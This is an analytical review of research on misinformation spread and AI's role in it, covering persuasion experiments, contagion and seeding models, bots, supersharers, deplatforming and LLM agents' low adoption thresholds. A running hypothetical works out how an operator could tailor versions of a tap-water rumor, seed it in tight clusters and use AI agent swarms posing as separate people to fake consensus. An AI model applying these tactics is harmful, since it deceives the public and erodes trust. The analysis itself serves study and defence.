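Experiments avoid the problem of flagging because the researchers choose what people see. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news* (2026), Stefkovics and Gere surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries. Each participant read eight short news items about the war in Ukraine, half of them false and half written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, without knowing which were which. The researchers gave GPT-4o a headline and asked it to write a short item and make a picture for it.

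On a four-point scale, people's willingness to share averaged 1.86 for AI-made items and 1.84 for human-made ones. They rated the AI-made items slightly more likely to be real, at 2.40 compared with 2.34. Whether an item was true made more difference to sharing, which averaged 1.93 for true items and 1.76 for false ones. Whether AI or a human made an item made little difference in any country.

This is good evidence that a person using GPT-4o with a simple prompt could match existing false news but not improve on it much. It is weaker evidence about an operator who tests many versions and keeps the best, or about the much stronger models available by late 2026. The survey also measured intentions to share rather than actual sharing, and most people did not want to share anything, which made differences hard to detect.

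Whether people think content is AI-made may affect sharing more than whether it is. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults short videos of everyday scenes, half of them made with tools such as Sora 2 and Veo 3. Participants correctly judged whether a video was AI-made 62.5 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Overconfident participants were more willing to share videos they thought were real and less willing to share ones they thought were AI-made. Participants were asked about the source just before they were asked about sharing, which may have made them weigh it more than they would while scrolling. The videos were also not false claims, so the study measures how people treat AI content in general.

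The evidence is mixed on how people respond to content they know is AI-made. A review, *Generative AI and health misinformation*, concludes that telling people misinformation is AI-made does not reliably make them think it is less accurate or reduce their willingness to share it. People may share an obvious fake as a joke.

Such a share counts toward a cascade but may persuade nobody, and a widely seen image can even undermine its message. *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action* reports that realistic images of floods, wildfires and hurricanes, meant to promote climate action, lowered support for it when viewers suspected that the images were artificial. Content can also change minds without looking like a viral falsehood. Kauk and colleagues cite research in which accurate but misleading content about COVID-19 vaccines increased hesitancy 46 times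 as much as outright misinformation did.

False messages also have no built-in advantage in persuasion. PsyPost's *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* describes four experiments in which people rated messages written to be truthful as more interesting and more persuasive than messages written to be false. GPT-3.5 wrote the messages in two of the experiments. The participants read whatever the researchers gave them, whereas a false claim on social media has usually already caught somebody's attention.

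Viewers' suspicion limits AI-made falsehoods, but its effect could easily weaken. Participants in Xue and colleagues' study mistook about 38 percent of the AI videos, which were made with 2025 tools, for real ones. As AI videos become harder to recognize, suspicion will reduce shares or credibility for fewer of them, although people may also come to doubt genuine footage.

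## Does AI targeting make falsehoods spread further?

Targeting can mean fitting a message to its reader or choosing where in a network to start spreading it. An operator spreading the water rumor could have a language model write one version for parents of newborns and another for retirees. Or the operator could write a single version and post it in a parents' group instead of a football forum.

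### What personalization adds

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write short messages on four political issues and tested them on 8,587 people. Some participants read a message tailored to their own demographic and political details, some read one tailored to the wrong details, and some read a single generic message. The tailored messages moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points and the generic one by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Messages tailored to the wrong details moved opinions by 3.12 points. Giving GPT-4 more details about the reader, up to nine, made no clear difference. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with critics that this result does not show that AI personalization cannot work.

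A much larger study did find a small gain from personalization. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Three ways of personalizing the conversation added an average of 0.43 points to the change in opinion, and none added more than 1 point. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the 8.34 it achieved with a basic instruction. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An operator who doesn't care about the truth would therefore gain more from one generic instruction than from personalizing each conversation.

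Smaller studies are more favorable to personalization. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political ads matched to a reader's personality worked better than unmatched ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that tailored donation appeals raised more than generic ones in one of two studies, while wrongly tailored appeals did worse in both. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

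The best-known evidence that targeting makes AI more persuasive has weakened. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and party, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more were 81 percent higher than in debates between two humans. The article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with those facts than without them, but Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (2026) because the estimated gain of 49 percent has a margin of error from −3 to +128 percent. The 0.43-point estimate is the better guide because it comes from far more people and issues.

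### From persuasion to spread

In a contagion model, personalization would raise the chance that an exposure leads to a share, or lower the number of sources a person needs before sharing. A gain of 0.43 points on 8.34 is about 5 percent. None of these experiments measured sharing, so applying the same percentage to it is an assumption.

An operator shows the water rumor to 1,000 parents, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of sharing it. Each share reaches nine more people, so the reproduction number is 0.9. A generic post gets 100 shares at first and about 1,000 in total, while a tailored post gets 105 at first and about 1,050 in total. The gain stays at 5 percent because the operator tailored the post only for its first readers. If wording meant for somebody else cuts later readers' chance of sharing from 10 to 9 percent, the reproduction number falls to 0.81 and the tailored post's total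 to about 550.

People's contacts often resemble them, so wording that suits one parent may suit the next. If it worked equally well on everyone down the chain, the reproduction number would rise to 0.945 and the total to about 1,900. But then the message wouldn't need to be personal, because one good version for parents would work on the whole group.

The result is similar if targeting lowers people's thresholds. *Integrating behavioral experimental findings into dynamical models to inform social change interventions* (Tanase, Algesheimer and Mariani, 2024) defines a person's threshold as their resistance to a choice divided by the weight they give to other people's choices. Someone with a resistance of 3 and a weight of 10 makes the choice once 30 percent of their contacts have. A message that cuts resistance by 5 percent lowers the threshold to 28.5 percent. A person with ten contacts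 still needs three of them, and one with 200 contacts needs 57 instead of 60. The message would have to cut resistance by a third for the person with ten contacts to need only two.

Changing someone's mind is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied 14,779 people and found that a short conversation with an AI model raised the signing of real petitions by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Of the eight strategies tested, supplying facts was the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among those who already did. Resharing is also an action, so a version of the rumor written to persuade doubters may not be the one that believers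 forward.

AI is most persuasive in conversation, which is also the hardest form to pass on. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, writing 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Much of the advantage therefore comes from the amount of information in a long exchange, and someone who forwards only the conclusion leaves out most of that information.

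Such conversations also have to happen before they can change anyone's mind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a custom chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions in that group had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The chatbot never mentioned the policy to four in ten people in the group, even though the researchers had added features that steered users toward economic topics. The study tested arguments about a policy, not a falsehood, but a chatbot would have even fewer chances to bring up a false rumor about one city's tap water.

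### Matching content to people's views

Tailoring could spread falsehoods further if people share only what is close to their own opinion. *An "Opinion Reproduction Number" for Infodemics* uses a bounded-confidence model of this behavior. Each person has an opinion between 0 and 1 and shares a post the first time they see it if its position is within a fixed distance of that opinion. The reproduction number is the proportion of people whose opinions are within that distance of the post, multiplied by the average number of contacts.

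Suppose 0 means complete trust in the water company, 1 means complete distrust, and people's views are spread evenly between them. Everyone has five contacts on average and accepts posts within 0.2 of their own view. A post at 0.5 suits 40 percent of people, so its reproduction number is 2. A post at 1 suits only 20 percent, because nobody holds a more extreme view, so its reproduction number is 1, the point where cascades stall. Toning the rumor down from "the company is poisoning infants" to "the company should have warned parents" could double its reproduction number.

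The same tolerance limits how far a post can spread. A post at 0.5 can spread only to the 40 percent of people who are open to it, however many contacts they have. In simulations of 2,000 people, shares leveled off at about 800. With five contacts each, the post reaches about 32 percent. An operator could get past this limit by using AI to write three versions, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so that everyone is open to at least one. By the model's formulas, roughly 80 percent of people would then share some version of the rumor. This gain is far larger than the persuasion experiments suggest, and it comes from fitting the message to three broad groups rather than to individuals.

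The gain disappears if each version cannot sustain itself. At a tolerance of 0.08, every version has a reproduction number of at most 0.8, and ten versions produce ten small cascades. The model assumes that one exposure is enough, so it doesn't capture the risk that if versions seem to make different claims, each will have too few sources to spread. But it also leaves out the tendency of real contacts to think alike, which would help each version spread within its own camp.

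### Where to start

The best accounts to start with depend on how many sources people need before they share. Suppose an operator can plant the water rumor with two people. Under simple contagion, each exposure has a 10 percent chance of leading to a share. Under complex contagion, everyone shares after seeing the rumor from two sources. The table shows how many more people share in the first round.

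| Who posts first | Simple contagion | Threshold of two |
|---|---|---|
| Two popular accounts with separate audiences of 60 | 12 | 0 |
| Two popular accounts with the same audience of 60 | 11.4 | 60 |
| Two members of a parents' group of 12 who all know each other | 1.9 | 10 |

Under simple contagion, the overlap between the two parents' audiences means they reach slightly fewer people. With a threshold of two, that overlap lets them spread a falsehood further than two popular accounts with no followers in common. The two parents are also probably much easier to recruit or imitate.

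*Think Globally, Act Locally* (Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu, 2020) proves more generally that when people share only after a fixed number of their contacts have, and the network is not too sparse, the best plan under certain mild assumptions is to put every seed in one community. In simple contagion, by contrast, nearby seeds tend to reduce each other's effects. Which people are seeded within a group may matter little. *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) reports almost no difference between seeding a row of neighbors and seeding one person plus some randomly chosen contacts.

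Concentrating seeds can backfire when a few people have most of the contacts. In simulations in *Influence maximization under limited network information* (2022), seeding a well-connected person and that person's direct contacts did not reach large parts of the network, while the same number of seeds chosen from people's well-connected neighbors reached all of it. The clustered seeds had too few links out of their cluster, which is the same problem of narrow bridges.

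How readily a seed's contacts share a rumor can matter more than how many contacts it has. An account with 60 contacts, three of whom would share the rumor after hearing it from one source, gets three shares in the first round. A parent with 15 contacts gets nine shares if nine of them would share after one source because they already distrust the water company.

To use this, an operator has to know people's thresholds, and Tanase and colleagues showed how to estimate them. They asked 300 people to choose among hypothetical messaging apps and 296 to choose among energy policies, showing the percentage of friends or peers who already backed each option. From these choices, they estimated how much other people's support influenced each person. The resulting thresholds predicted choices left out of the estimation better than random thresholds did.

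The researchers then simulated spread on real school friendship networks and scored each seeding rule by the number of people who took up the app or backed the policy, minus the cost of recruiting the seeds. If the cost depended only on how reluctant the seeds were, the best rule was to start with people who had the most low-threshold neighbors. If popular people cost more, as influencers do, the best rule was to start with people from whom a contagion that needs several sources could travel farthest. Without the estimated thresholds, this second rule did much worse, and with few seeds it did no better than choosing people at random.

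Reinforcement could matter in far fewer cases in the policy experiment. Only 20 percent of person-policy pairs had a threshold that other people's support could meet, compared with 61 percent for the apps. In the other 80 percent, people would back the policy at once or never. If political falsehoods resemble energy policies, an operator would do better to target people who are already receptive than to focus on clusters. A rumor about tap water may be closer to the apps, because few people hold a settled position on it.

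AI might help an operator more with targeting than with wording. Salvi and colleagues cite research in which AI systems inferred personal attributes from people's likes and posts, and an operator could use such inferences to find neighborhoods full of people who distrust the water company. But guessing someone's politics is different from estimating their threshold, and Tanase and colleagues estimated thresholds by surveying people. These studies don't test whether AI can estimate thresholds from public posts well enough to choose better seeds.

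### Exposing the least sophisticated users

An operator might instead look for the people who reason least carefully. Mueller-Frank (2024), in *As strong as the weakest node*, modeled a network in which people form beliefs from their contacts' opinions, some by a simple rule and others by a more sophisticated one. If even one misinformed person uses the simple rule, everyone in the network eventually believes the falsehood, including the sophisticated people, however little confidence that person has in it. A falsehood held with so little confidence has almost no effect if only sophisticated people encounter it.

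A simplified version shows how such a small influence can eventually shift a whole group. Ten parents rate the danger of the tap water from 0 to 1, and all start at 0. Each day they all move to the group's average, but one of them also gives 1 percent weight to the rumor, which puts the danger at 1. Nothing pulls the group back, so the average creeps toward 1. It takes almost two years to get halfway, and by then the maintenance work would be long over. If a second parent gives 1 percent weight each day to the official test results, which put the danger at 0, the group settles at 0.5 instead. The result therefore applies to the very long run in a network where nobody keeps checking the facts.

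Models also give different results about who is vulnerable. *Learning in a Post-Truth World* finds that sophisticated learners can be more likely than naive ones to fall for misinformation.

Even if Mueller-Frank is right, the result gives an operator little reason to target anyone. If one person in 100 uses the simple rule, showing the rumor to 500 random people has a 99 percent chance of reaching at least one who does. Defenders have a harder task. In IESE Business School's *Misinformation in social networks* (2026), Mueller-Frank recommends protecting the most vulnerable users and teaching them to process information better, but in the model, missing just one of them is enough for the rumor to spread.

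## How much does spread depend on deliberate deceivers?

An operator spreading the water rumor could post more often, write more appealing posts or choose readers more carefully. In *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared these tactics and infiltration in one simulation. In this section, adoption means sharing.

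### A simulated platform with bad actors

The simulation, SimSoM, uses a real network of 10,006 Twitter accounts from 2017, which followed about 180 others on average. All of them had shared news links, including at least one to a low-quality source, so they were more active and more exposed to misinformation than typical users. The researchers added about 500 inauthentic accounts, based on a rough estimate that 5 percent of Twitter accounts were bots.

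As in Qiu and colleagues' simulation, one user at a time either posts something new or reshares a recent post from their feed. Here the two actions are equally likely, and each feed holds the 15 latest posts. The user chooses which post to reshare with probability proportional to the product of its appeal, engagement and recency. Engagement is the number of times the accounts this user follows have shared the post. Recency falls as the post ages, along the curve that Wu and Huberman estimated for Digg.

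Each post also has a quality score, which stands for accuracy and other merits. Ordinary users' posts mostly have high quality and low appeal, while inauthentic accounts post only zero-quality content. Infiltration is the chance that an ordinary user follows any given inauthentic account. Deception is the chance that an inauthentic post has the highest possible appeal. Flooding is the number of times an inauthentic account shares each post, which inflates the post's engagement.

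Truong and colleagues measured relative quality, the average quality of the posts in ordinary users' feeds divided by the average in a network with no inauthentic accounts.

| Tactic | Infiltration | Relative quality |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration alone | 10% | Below 50% |
| Flooding, 64 times | 1% | Below 70% |
| Highest appeal for every inauthentic post | 1% | About 70% |
| Infiltration plus either flooding or highest appeal | 10% | 40% |
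| All three | 10% | 30% |

The December 2023 preprint, also by Truong and colleagues, gives the same result for flooding at 32 times instead of 64, but it defines flooding as a multiplier on exposure rather than engagement.

Infiltration does the most damage, but the tests aren't directly comparable. The tests of flooding and appeal used an infiltration of 1 percent, so their 70 percent already includes the harm from infiltration at that level. The test of infiltration alone went up to 10 percent, which is very high. At that level, the average user would follow 50 of 500 inauthentic accounts, more than a fifth of all the accounts that user follows.

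Real operations have reached far fewer people than the simulated ones in SimSoM. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, cite an estimate that 3.4 percent of Americans on Twitter followed an account run by Russia's influence campaign in 2016. In SimSoM, an infiltration of 1 percent means more than 99 percent of users follow at least one inauthentic account. To match the 3.4 percent, infiltration would have to be about 0.007 percent, lower than any value the researchers tested. The Russian campaign was only one operation, and the users in SimSoM are easier to reach than most, so the true figure for all inauthentic accounts is probably higher. Even so, the simulation is better evidence of what operators could do if more people followed them than of what they do now.

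Average quality across the network was higher when inauthentic accounts drew their followers mainly from popular users, from users who often shared misinformation or from one political side than when they drew followers at random. The low-quality posts competed with each other in the same feeds and went stale there, which protected other users. The targeted users were worse off, though, so targeting could still suit an operator who wants to frighten a particular group, such as parents of newborns.

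### Reinforcement without a threshold

SimSoM includes some social reinforcement, because a post that several contacts have shared has higher engagement. Suppose a parent's feed holds 15 posts with equal appeal and recency, and contacts have shared each of the other 14 once. If one contact has shared the water rumor, the parent has a 6.7 percent chance of choosing it when resharing a post. If three have, the chance is 17.6 percent. The second and third contacts each add a little less than the one before, and there is no threshold number of contacts at which the chance jumps.

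Engagement also includes repeat shares, so three shares from one account have the same effect as one share from each of three accounts. If one account shares the rumor 64 times, the parent's chance rises to 82 percent, whereas under a threshold those 64 shares would count as one source.

Infiltration would matter even more under a threshold. Suppose all 500 inauthentic accounts post the water rumor. At an infiltration of 0.1 percent, 1.4 percent of users follow at least three of those accounts, compared with 88 percent of users at an infiltration of 1 percent. A tenfold increase in infiltration would therefore spread the rumor to most users, even if no ordinary user passed it on.

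Like other network models, SimSoM leaves out the posts from strangers that platforms add to people's feeds. Truong and colleagues note that their results could differ on platforms that show many such posts.

### Falsehoods without an operator

SimSoM cannot show how much misinformation comes from deceivers, because the answer is built into its assumptions. Its formula for ordinary users' posts gives fewer than 1 percent of them a quality below one half. Honest mistakes, such as a parent misreading a maintenance notice, are therefore rare in the model, and almost everything false comes from the operator's accounts.

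*Modeling Misinformation as a Commons Problem* (Malhotra, 2026) instead simulates a population without operators, in which people divide their attention between credible content and misinformation. Attention to credible content repairs a shared stock of trust, and attention to misinformation damages it. If people give both kinds equal attention and the damage is four times as strong as the repair, trust settles at 20 percent of its maximum. Low trust makes credible content harder to process, so people turn to misinformation, which lowers trust further.

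Misinformation came to dominate when damage was strong, repair was weak and people already leaned toward misinformation at the start. The simulation therefore shows that a collapse can happen without a deliberate deceiver, but not that a collapse is likely. When Malhotra added a temporary surge of misinformation, the system moved toward a state of lower trust, so removing a deceiver who caused such a surge might not undo the damage.

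### A few accounts do most of the sharing

The best evidence for focusing on particular actors is that a small group of people posts most of the links to fake news. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues matched Twitter accounts to voter records and studied 664,391 registered US voters during the 2020 election. They counted a link as fake news if it led to a site that looks like a news outlet but lacks the editorial standards of one. The 2,107 people they call supersharers, 0.3 percent of the panel, posted 80 percent of these links.

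Supersharers were 58 years old on average, and 59 percent were women. They seem to have posted manually. Three-quarters of their tweets were retweets, they posted at normal hours, and at most about 7 percent of them looked automated. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues do not know whether the supersharers were activists, shared falsehoods unintentionally or meant to mislead.

Supersharers accounted for a much smaller share of the fake news people saw than of the fake news posted. About 5 percent of the panel followed a supersharer, and supersharers supplied 24 percent of the fake news available to their average follower. The rest came from other accounts the follower had chosen to follow.

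Researchers find a different group when they look for the accounts behind widely shared posts instead of the accounts that post most. DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, ranked accounts by how many retweets their links to untrustworthy sites received in January and February 2020. The ranking was close to the best possible for predicting whose posts would spread the most such content over the next eight months. The top accounts included pundits, low-credibility news outlets, people affiliated with those outlets and influencers with around 14,000 followers. Most of these accounts operate openly, and a pundit with a large audience can spread such content without infiltrating a community.

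Bots may account for less of the spread than earlier research suggested. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* reports that likely bots, identified with a program called Botometer, were 6 percent of the accounts that shared low-credibility articles but posted 31 percent of the tweets linking to them. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues used a later version of Botometer and checked a sample of the accounts it flagged. If its scores were accurate, at least 70 percent of these accounts should have been bots, but only about 7 percent of the flagged supersharers seemed to be. However, their panel contains only accounts matched to real voters, so it excludes most fake accounts. It can show that ordinary citizens share a great deal of fake news, but not how much the people who run fake accounts add.

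Money is another motive. In *The Role of AI Agents for Online Information Disorders*, Pierri (2025) describes research in which about 800 verified accounts accounted for 35 percent of the daily reshares of vaccine misinformation on Twitter, and judges that financial incentives probably drove them. Someone who posts for money may not care whether a claim is true and could switch to accurate content if it paid as well, unlike an operator who wants people to believe the falsehood.

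### Swarms that could fake a consensus

Generative AI might make deliberate deceivers much more important in spreading falsehoods. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns of groups of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they post. The agents would adapt to people's responses in real time, work across platforms and need little human oversight.

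Their main worry is that a swarm could fake a consensus. Earlier bots repeated the same message, which made them easier to detect. A swarm could have one agent complain about a rash, another ask whether anyone else's tap water smells odd, and a third post the false claim about the chemicals. A reader would count three sources, although one operator controls them all.

This argument is strong if claims spread by complex contagion, as long as a parent sees several of the agents and takes them for different people. Agents could also join a parents' group months in advance and discuss sleep and feeding until members trusted them. Schroeder and colleagues add that a swarm could test many versions of a message and keep the ones that work. All of this would reduce the labor of infiltration.

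Schroeder and colleagues present the harms of AI swarms as conditional. Their main historical example is Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that human labor limited the campaign and that AI could overcome this limit. But the content may have reached so few people because few others wanted it. If so, a swarm would mostly produce more posts for the same 1 percent. The 2016 figures are compatible with both explanations, which would lead to very different forecasts.

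AI swarms also remain largely hypothetical. In October 2026, Schroeder and Badji wrote in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, although the technology needed for them was advancing quickly.

### How operations that use AI have fared

Known influence operations have used AI mostly to produce more content. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, examined nine operations, including several linked to Russia and China. AI had made them faster and larger, but their content was still poor and, judging by engagement, few real people shared it.

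Some deceptive operations made basic mistakes. CopyCop, a Russia-linked operation, set up more than 200 websites in 2025, many of them imitating news outlets and political organizations. Some of its articles still contained the instructions given to the AI. A Chinese network that disguised articles from the state broadcaster CGTN left CGTN's logo on some of its images. Other operations used fake presenters whose lips didn't match their words.

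In contagion terms, these operations had many seeds and a reproduction number close to zero. They could still reach people directly. Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 YouTube channels promoting pro-China views, got 120 million views on more than 4,500 videos, about 27,000 per video. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy don't count this as organic success because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. But people can watch a video without commenting, so low engagement is better evidence that people didn't spread the videos than that nobody saw them.

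Investigators find clumsy operations more easily than careful ones, so the nine cases probably make AI-assisted deception look less competent than it is. The models available in late 2026 are also much better than those behind most of these campaigns. But an operation that persuaded huge numbers of people would be hard to hide completely. The report is good evidence that cheap AI content alone doesn't produce large cascades, and weaker evidence about what a patient operator could do.

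Some of what looks like political deception may be commercial. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe a set of X accounts that pushed both pro-China and anti-China messages and repeated their campaigns weekly. They think a commercial firm was probably using AI to serve several clients. Accounts that posted AI-made misinformation on X also tended to have fewer followers than accounts that posted other misinformation.

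### What removing the operators would show

The number of posts an operator makes is a poor measure of how much a rumor's spread depends on that operator. Suppose fake accounts made 200 of the water rumor's 4,000 shares. If those 200 posts were seeds and the reproduction number was 0.9, each led to an average of ten shares, including itself, and the operator was responsible for 2,000 shares. If the 200 were late reshares of a rumor that was already dying out, the cascade would have been nearly as large without them.

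Removing the accounts would help to tell these cases apart. The explanations make different predictions about what everyone else would do afterward.

| What mainly drives sharing | If a platform removes known operators | If it removes the most prolific sharers |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate operators | Sharing by ordinary users falls too, and stays low until the operators return | Sharing falls mainly if the prolific sharers work for operators or pass on their content |
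| A few prolific sharers, whatever their motives | Little changes beyond the operators' own posts | Sharing falls sharply and stays low unless others take their place |
| Wide demand for the claims | Little changes beyond the operators' own posts | Sharing falls at first, then recovers as others supply the same claims |

Past data suggest that removing prolific sharers would reduce the sharing of fake news. In their supplementary materials, Baribi-Bartov and colleagues identified 1,639 supersharers from their activity in August 2020 and estimated that suspending them at the end of that month would have cut the panel's fake news links from September to November by 67 percent. This calculation only subtracts the removed people's posts. It assumes that nobody replaces them and that they don't return with new accounts, so it cannot test the prediction about demand.

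The largest real test came after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, when Twitter suddenly removed 70,000 accounts that had been spreading misinformation. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024) tracked more than 500,000 active users and found that less misinformation circulated afterward, including among people who had followed the removed accounts. A cascade model predicts some of that decline, because followers can't reshare posts that no longer reach them. The researchers could not determine the size of the effect because the removal coincided with the reaction to the attack. Many users who had spread misinformation but weren't removed also left Twitter around then, which would make the removal look more effective than it was.

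Later studies are less encouraging about how long such effects last. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* examined vaccine-skeptical content from a community of right-wing leaders that had included President Trump's account. After the removal, the odds of seeing such content from this community were about one-seventh of what earlier data predicted. The odds were a little over a third of the predicted level during a later period, when Twitter suspended users after repeated violations, and the decline then partly reversed. *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* reports that studies disagree about whether such removals work, partly because removed users may move to platforms with fewer rules and more radical content. A fall in sharing on Twitter may therefore be larger than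 the fall across all platforms.

The January 2021 removal suggests that a few accounts matter, but it doesn't show that deliberate deception matters. Twitter removed accounts for what they spread, and the 70,000 probably included sincere believers, people seeking attention and professional propagandists. Removing any of these groups would reduce sharing in much the same way.

The restrictions on Russian state media after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine come closer to a test of removing known deceivers. Pierri and colleagues studied nearly 20 million Facebook posts and more than 250 million tweets from the war's first months. Russian propaganda declined after platforms changed their policies, the European Union imposed sanctions and Russia itself banned some platforms. Other low-credibility content held steady and still attracted considerable engagement. If Russian outlets had been driving it,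 it should have fallen too. The war also created new demand for news, which could have hidden a modest decline, but the result fits the view that most low-credibility content did not depend on these outlets.

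## What changes when AI systems pass claims on?

A parent might ask an AI agent to follow the school and neighborhood groups and repost anything useful to other parents, and the agent could repost the water rumor without anyone meaning harm. A chatbot could also find the rumor online and repeat it to someone who asks about tap water, and that person might post the answer where another chatbot finds it. The rumor can spread in both ways without an operator, though an operator can also use them.

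### How readily AI agents follow others

An agent's effect on spread depends partly on how many of its contacts must adopt something before the agent does. Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) estimated this number in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* by giving five language models the two choice experiments that Tanase and colleagues had given to people. In these experiments, adoption meant choosing an energy policy or a messaging app, not sharing or believing a claim.

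The researchers told each model to answer as one of the human participants, with that person's age, gender, education, income and, for the policies, political orientation. The model then made 14 choices. For each one, it saw how many friends backed each of three options, then picked one option or none. The researchers calculated the model's thresholds the same way Tanase and colleagues had.

In both experiments, all five models had lower average thresholds than people. People's thresholds clustered at the two extremes, whereas most of the models' thresholds were close to zero. The table shows the influence of friends' support on the policy choices as a share of the influence of all the features shown.

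| Who chose | Importance of friends' support |
|---|---|
| People | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 32.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.8% |

GPT-5 mini is the exception, but only on this measure. It gave friends' support more weight than people did in absolute terms, but a smaller share of the total weight because it also weighted the other features more heavily. Its average threshold was still below the human one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 date from about the same time and relied on friends about twice as much as people did, so GPT-5 mini's low share does not show that newer models are growing more independent.

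Feng and colleagues then simulated spread on 18 friendship networks from American schools, with 25 to 1,877 students each. They took some students' thresholds from the human answers and the rest from a model's answers, and started with 1 percent of students as adopters. Students could adopt only if at least one friend had. When GPT-3.5 agents made up a fifth of the network, policies gained 1.14 times as much support as in an all-human network, and the apps gained 2.22 times as many users. Adoption rose with the share of agents for every model and for all four ways of choosing the initial adopters. The researchers call this the amplifier effect.

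Suppose a parent has ten contacts and shares the water rumor after seeing it from three of them. Two of the contacts are AI agents that repost anything they have seen once. If a neighbor among the contacts posts the rumor and both agents follow that neighbor, the parent soon sees it from three sources. All three trace back to one post, but the feed doesn't make that obvious.

The figures of 1.14 and 2.22 should not be applied to rumors, because a messaging app, like the mobile data in the coupon experiment, is more useful when friends have it too, and a rumor is not. None of the options was false, and the models had nothing to look up. An agent that could read the water company's notice might decline to repost the rumor. The simulations also replace people with agents, while in practice agents may join as extra contacts. Under a fractional threshold, extra agents that stay silent would make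 sharing less likely.

The measurements also go out of date quickly. When Feng and colleagues ran further checks, two of the five models were no longer available and a third had changed substantially. For GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the lower thresholds held up under four wordings of the task, so the wording probably doesn't explain them. But anyone who wants to know the threshold of an agent in use today has to measure it again.

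### Contagion among agents

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* comes closer to rumors because it tests claims, such as a prediction of tomorrow's temperature in Boston. The researchers told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted a claim as true and that the others had not weighed in. They then measured how likely the agent was to accept it too, by replying "adopt" instead of "decline". The probability followed an S-shaped curve, as in complex contagion.

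The number of endorsements an agent needed before accepting a claim varied widely. An agent accepted a plausible claim after three endorsements from experts but needed more than nine from unreliable peers. A reported temperature that was easy to accept in normal weather became harder to accept if the agent had read about a heat wave. The agent's instructions mattered most. Agents instructed to be credulous accepted claims after one endorsement, while those instructed to be skeptical never accepted them, however many peers had.

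Whoever writes an agent's instructions therefore sets much of its threshold, so language models do not necessarily amplify rumors. Skeptical agents could slow their spread.

The researchers next put 30 agents on a network and let them influence one another. For claims near the tipping point between spreading widely and spreading little, an average of 67 percent of agents accepted the claim on a clustered network, compared with 43 percent on a nearly random one with the same number of contacts. The difference was smaller but in the same direction with a second language model and with a second kind of claim, about commuting times. Runs with identical settings could end with most agents accepting a claim or with few doing so, as in Watts's simulations near the upper limit of contacts.

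A false consensus among these agents was also hard to undo. The researchers added agents that never gave up the claim, continuing until the rest of the group accepted it. When they then took away those agents' influence, the group still accepted the claim. The gap between the pressure needed to create a consensus and the pressure needed to keep it was widest for the least plausible claims. If agents in real use behaved this way, removing an operator's accounts after a group of agents had accepted the water rumor would be too late to undo the consensus.

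The experiment's design favored complex contagion, however. The number of believing peers was almost the only evidence an agent had, so it was reasonable to rely on it. Agents could not check a forecast, and the simulation ended before the next day's temperature could show whether it was right. Both language models were also very small, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and much weaker than the models behind most agents in late 2026. The study is good evidence that complex contagion can occur among agents that judge claims by how many peers believe them, but weak evidence about agents that can search for information themselves.

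### Do people discount endorsements from AI?

The school simulations treat an agent's endorsement like a friend's. Feng and colleagues note that people who recognize a contact as artificial may give its endorsement less weight, which would weaken the amplifier effect, or more weight where they tend to trust algorithms. The experiments do not test either possibility.

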